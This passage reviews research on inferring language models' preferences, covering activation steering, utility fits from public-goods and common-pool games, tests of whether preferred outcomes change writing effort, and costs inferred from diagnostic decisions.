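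Gilg and colleagues tested whether this signal affects choices by adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Depending on the amount, Gemma chose the boosted task anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time, while a random direction had no effect. The same method produced no comparable change in Qwen. They also found several unrelated directions that tracked preferences, so they don't claim that the probe's direction is the only one.

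The probe is trained on utilities fitted to choices, so it reproduces any errors in their spacing. If a model's choices barely determine the gap in utility between two groups of tasks, even an accurate probe will reproduce an arbitrary gap. An observer could use the intervention as a separate measure, by recording how much of the direction he must add to make the model switch tasks and treating that amount as an indifference point. This would work on a model that always makes the same choice, but the unit would be internal to that model, and the amount would measure strength of preference only if equal additions had equal effects on value.

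## Preferences inferred from language models playing games

If a utility function fitted to a language model's answers describes what the model values, it should also predict what the model does in other situations. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this with games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated each model's values together with how consistently it acted on them. The estimates carried over fairly well from one game to another, but the same models' answers to standard preference tests implied quite different values.

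### Three games

In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Each round, both players receive 10 tokens and simultaneously choose a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt states the partner's rule, such as copying the model's previous choice.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and the two returns add up to more than one.
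- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is effort spent on a shared resource. Too much effort lowers the return for both players and can destroy the resource.

Choices also change an environmental score, which never adds to anyone's earnings.

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played under 24 personas (prompts describing priorities, such as caring only about one's own earnings) and in a control condition with no persona. There were 500 scenarios per game, with different payoffs, partners and numbers of rounds.

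### From values to choices

Abels and colleagues call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. It assigns each outcome the utility

U = [m × ((1 − a) × own tokens + a × partner's tokens) − q × |difference in tokens| + e × environmental score] / 10.

Here m is the weight on money, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The number q measures how much the player dislikes inequality, and is negative if the player likes it. The weight on the environment is e. The weights must satisfy m + |q| + e = 1.

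Five further numbers describe how the player turns these values into choices. It discounts later changes in utility by a factor γ per round. On a fraction s of decisions, it looks only at the current round. It then follows the Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature β, after adding a bonus or penalty for repeating its previous choice. Finally, on a fraction ε of decisions it lapses and picks any of the eleven numbers at random. The probability of an action is therefore

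P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − s) × P(planning ahead) + s × P(current round only)] + ε/11.

A Bayesian fit estimates all these numbers together, because several of them can explain the same behaviour. A low contribution might come from selfishness or from poor planning, and scenarios of different lengths help distinguish them. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.75 tokens to each player, and the partner copies the model's last choice. A model that contributes a token in the first of two rounds loses 0.25 tokens in that round but gains 0.75 in the second. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes everything in the first round and nothing in the second if γ is above 1/3. A selfish player who looks only at the current round never contributes. A player who values the partner's earnings enough contributes in both rounds.

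The separation still depends on assuming these particular kinds of error. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### Why the weights must add up to one

Choices can't separate β from the scale of the weights, so they reveal only the share a and two exchange rates, e/m and q/m. The ratio e/m is how many tokens a unit of environmental score is worth to the player, and q/m is how many tokens the player would give up to shrink the earnings gap by one. Requiring the weights to add up to one selects one of many equivalent descriptions. Buchanan and Foster dealt with the same ambiguity by giving expected return a weight of 1 and estimating the scale separately.

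Because of this convention, a higher fitted β doesn't always mean more consistent choices about money. Suppose a selfish player with m = 1 and β = 20 chooses between two actions that differ only by one token of its own earnings. The log-odds of choosing the better action are 20 × 1/10 = 2, so the player takes it 88% of the time. A player with m = 0.25 and the same β takes it only 62% of the time, and would need a β of 80 to match the first player.

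### What repeated and varied scenarios contribute

Each model played 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, which makes 1,400 episodes per game for each persona. Repeating a scenario shows how much a model's choice varies when nothing else does, which helps estimate β and the lapse rate. Using many different scenarios helps estimate the weights, even if the model always plays the same scenario in the same way.

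For example, consider the last round of the public goods game for a player who cares only about money. If tokens convert equally for both players, it contributes when

a > (1 − return to self) / (1 − return to self + return to partner).

The threshold for a is 0.25 when both returns are 0.75, and 0.025 when both are 0.975. A player who contributes only in the second case has a value of a between 0.025 and 0.25. This is the same kind of evidence as an indifference point.

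However, β also reflects errors in the fitted utility function. Suppose a model contributes 5 tokens in all ten repetitions of a scenario where the fitted utility favours 10. The fit counts these as ten departures from the best action, which lowers β or raises the lapse rate, even though the model's choice never varied. Abels and colleagues note that β doesn't distinguish poor evaluation from variable choice. An observer could separate them by checking whether choices vary as much between repetitions as the fitted β predicts.

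### When play barely varies

If a model always takes the action its fitted weights favour, the likelihood keeps rising with β, just as it did for the agent who always chose tea. The prior keeps the estimate of β finite. Abels and colleagues gave 1/β a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.05, which puts half the probability on values of β above about 30 and less than 2% on values above 1,000. For a model that almost always chooses the favoured action, the prior would therefore mainly determine the upper end of the estimate.

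Choices can still determine the weights well, but only where different weights favour different actions in some scenario. In a single round of the public goods game, the highest threshold for a in any scenario is about 0.64, so a perfectly consistent player who cares only about money would contribute everything whether its a was 0.7 or 1.

Abels and colleagues do not report their fitted values of β, an analysis of nearly constant play, or a parameter-recovery test, in which researchers simulate players with known weights and check whether the fit recovers them. Running such a test at β = 10, 100 and 1,000 would show which weights can still be measured as choices become less random.

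### Recovering instructed priorities

The personas are a partial substitute because their intended weights are known. The table compares some of these weights with the average estimates from the games and from a separate set of preference tests.

| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) = 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) = 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
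| Money (m) = 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) = 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) = 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality (q) = −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (q) = −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (q) = 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. These figures pool all the weights, so the extreme personas probably account for much of the agreement. Intermediate weights were harder to recover, and estimates from the games hardly distinguished a money weight of 1/3 from one of 1/2. Even extreme weights were not always recovered. When models were prompted to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

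Some of these mismatches may not be errors. The personas describe priorities in words, for instance that the player cares strongly about both its own earnings and the environment. The intended weights of 1/2 each make one environmental unit worth exactly one token, but the persona prompt doesn't state this exchange rate, so a model could sensibly follow the prompt with a different one.

### Predicting new choices

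Abels and colleagues then fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They scored the predictions on six measures, including accuracy and the probability given to the observed choices. In every game, fitting both the weights and the behavioural numbers predicted better on all six measures than fixing the weights at their intended values and fitting only the behavioural numbers, so the departures from the intended weights were at least partly systematic. They plotted the gains but didn't state their sizes.

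The full model also beat a version that fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect optimisation, with no planning errors or lapses and β set to 10,000 to approximate infinity. Under that version, if a player with m = 1 gives up a single token by mistake, the log-odds against the choice are 1,000, so it adds about 1,000 nats to the log loss, compared with 2.4 for a random guess among eleven actions. A few odd choices can therefore distort the fitted weights, which is an extreme case of the harm from assuming too high a β.

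Such a rigid model was almost certain to have a worse log loss, so its lower accuracy is better evidence against it. But none of the comparisons includes a model that fits the weights and β without the other four mechanisms (discounting, short planning, repetition and lapses). The comparisons therefore show that allowing for error helps, but not whether those four mechanisms add anything beyond ordinary Boltzmann noise.

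### Transfer between games

Abels and colleagues tested transfer by using all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly perfect optimiser that had the persona's intended weights. The transferred model was at least as accurate in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It was slightly less accurate on transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen, and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. It always gave the observed choices a higher probability, but Abels and colleagues attribute the size of that advantage mainly to the optimiser being nearly deterministic.

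The transfer included β and the other behavioural numbers as well as the weights, so better predictions don't by themselves show that values carried over. Comparing the weights alone is a more direct test. Weights estimated from one game generally tracked those estimated from another about as well as the intended weights did, and sometimes better.

Both results concern personas, however, and the persona prompt was in the model's context in every game. The transfer may mainly show that models follow an instruction in similar ways. Evidence about a model's values without such instructions comes from the control condition, where a was close to zero in every game for all three models. The weight on the environment was close to zero in the common-pool game but higher in the collective-risk dilemma.

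### Games against preference tests

The separate tests had 15 sets of choices, ten from earlier research and five new. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens for itself and a contribution to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility to these choices, with β and a lapse rate but no planning.

In the control condition, all three models' answers implied that they valued the recipient's tokens about as much as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. They also gave the environment substantially more weight in the tests than in the games. To rule out planning as the cause of these differences, Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The models consistently earned more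 for themselves than predicted.

The difference in environmental weight may be partly due to the type of environmental benefit. The tests used donations to an environmental organisation or the retirement of emission permits, whereas the games used an abstract score. A model could reasonably care more about the donations and permits than about the score. This explanation doesn't apply to the partner's earnings, which were tokens for another player in both settings.

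### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Using the method from *Utility Engineering*, they fitted utilities for seven models in four areas. Three areas involved saving lives (of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species), and the fourth involved political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

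Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges picked its text as the best. Each comparison paired a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

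| Comparison | How often the first text won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so promising these outcomes had at most a small effect on average. The other comparisons show that the judges could detect differences in quality, and the models had room to improve. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can affect the writing, though Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught models to avoid.

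Larger gaps in fitted utility did not reliably produce larger effects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhou and Ackerman collected the original choices at temperature zero, so the choice frequencies are a poor measure of how strong each preference was. But if models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, those outcomes should still have won somewhat more often, since that prediction depends only on the order of the preferences.

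### Costs inferred from diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred trade-offs from decisions under uncertainty. They described patients to four models and separately asked for the probability p of an illness and for a diagnosis. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Its expected costs are

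- (1 − p) × cost of a false positive, if it diagnoses the illness;
- p × cost of a false negative, if it rules the illness out;
- the cost of deferral, if it defers.

Suppose these costs are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. The model should rule the illness out when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5 and defer in between. An observer who knows the values of p at which the model's decision changes can calculate the ratios of the costs. Yamin and colleagues did this with the Boltzmann rule, fixing β at 1 to set the scale of the costs.

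The method requires a model's decisions to change with p. Some models almost always deferred, which makes their estimated cost of deferral close to zero. If a model defers at every p from 0.05 to 0.95, its deferral cost is at most a twentieth of each of the other costs, but the ratio of its false-negative cost to its false-positive cost could be anything. The models were also asked what they would decide if they had to, and those answers could help determine that ratio.

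Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the costs and calculated how often each set of costs implied the decision the model had made.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the model's own p in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
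| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions those costs were used to predict, which favours them in the comparison with stated costs. If a model always defers, a deferral cost of zero would also predict 100% of its decisions, but this tells us little about its values. The models were asked what the costs should be, not which costs they had used, so a mismatch between stated and inferred costs shows that a model's advice differs from its behaviour, but not necessarily that it misdescribes itself.

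When the prompt specified the costs to use, the inferred ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Why preferences carry over poorly

One possible reason is that nobody measured the strength of the preferences. This could explain why larger utility gaps did not have a larger effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. It explains much less of the difference between games and tests, because many of the tests varied the terms of trade and so could measure exchange rates. A model that values a stranger's tokens as much as its own should not ignore the stranger's tokens in a game.

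Another possibility is that the preferences depend on context. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, adding a model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt changed its inferred costs considerably and made it defer less. The patient's details were the same, so the way the question presented the uncertainty evidently mattered. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar effect in shopping decisions. Models chose the premium option 248% more often when a purchase was described as a special treat instead of a normal one. People also respond to such cues, so this sensitivity doesn't mean that a model has no preferences, but an observer has to count the context as part of the choice the model faces.

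An apparent reversal doesn't always show that a model's values are unstable. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a given principle differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one of the paper's examples asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then describes a car that must hit two people to save five. Someone with stable values could answer these two questions differently.

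The original choices may also not have expressed preferences, since slight associations can decide a forced choice between "A" and "B". Zhou and Ackerman's result fits this explanation, but it also fits a model that has preferences and writes as well as the prompt asks, whatever the reward. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This suggests that the rankings affect some behaviour beyond the original questions.

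Changing how the choice is described would help separate these explanations. In the final round of the public goods game, a model that knows its partner's choice is choosing among eleven outcomes. Researchers could offer the same outcomes as a plain list, without mentioning a game. If the model became more generous, the new description must have caused the change, since the payoffs would be identical.

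The other experiment would let a model choose between writing a short report that funds a less preferred outcome and a longer one that funds a preferred outcome, and then require it to write the report it chose. Researchers could lengthen the second report until the model switched. If the switching point changed with the outcomes offered, that would show that the model's ranking of outcomes guides what it does. The switching point would also measure the strength of the preference in pages, even if the model always made the same choice when given the same two options.
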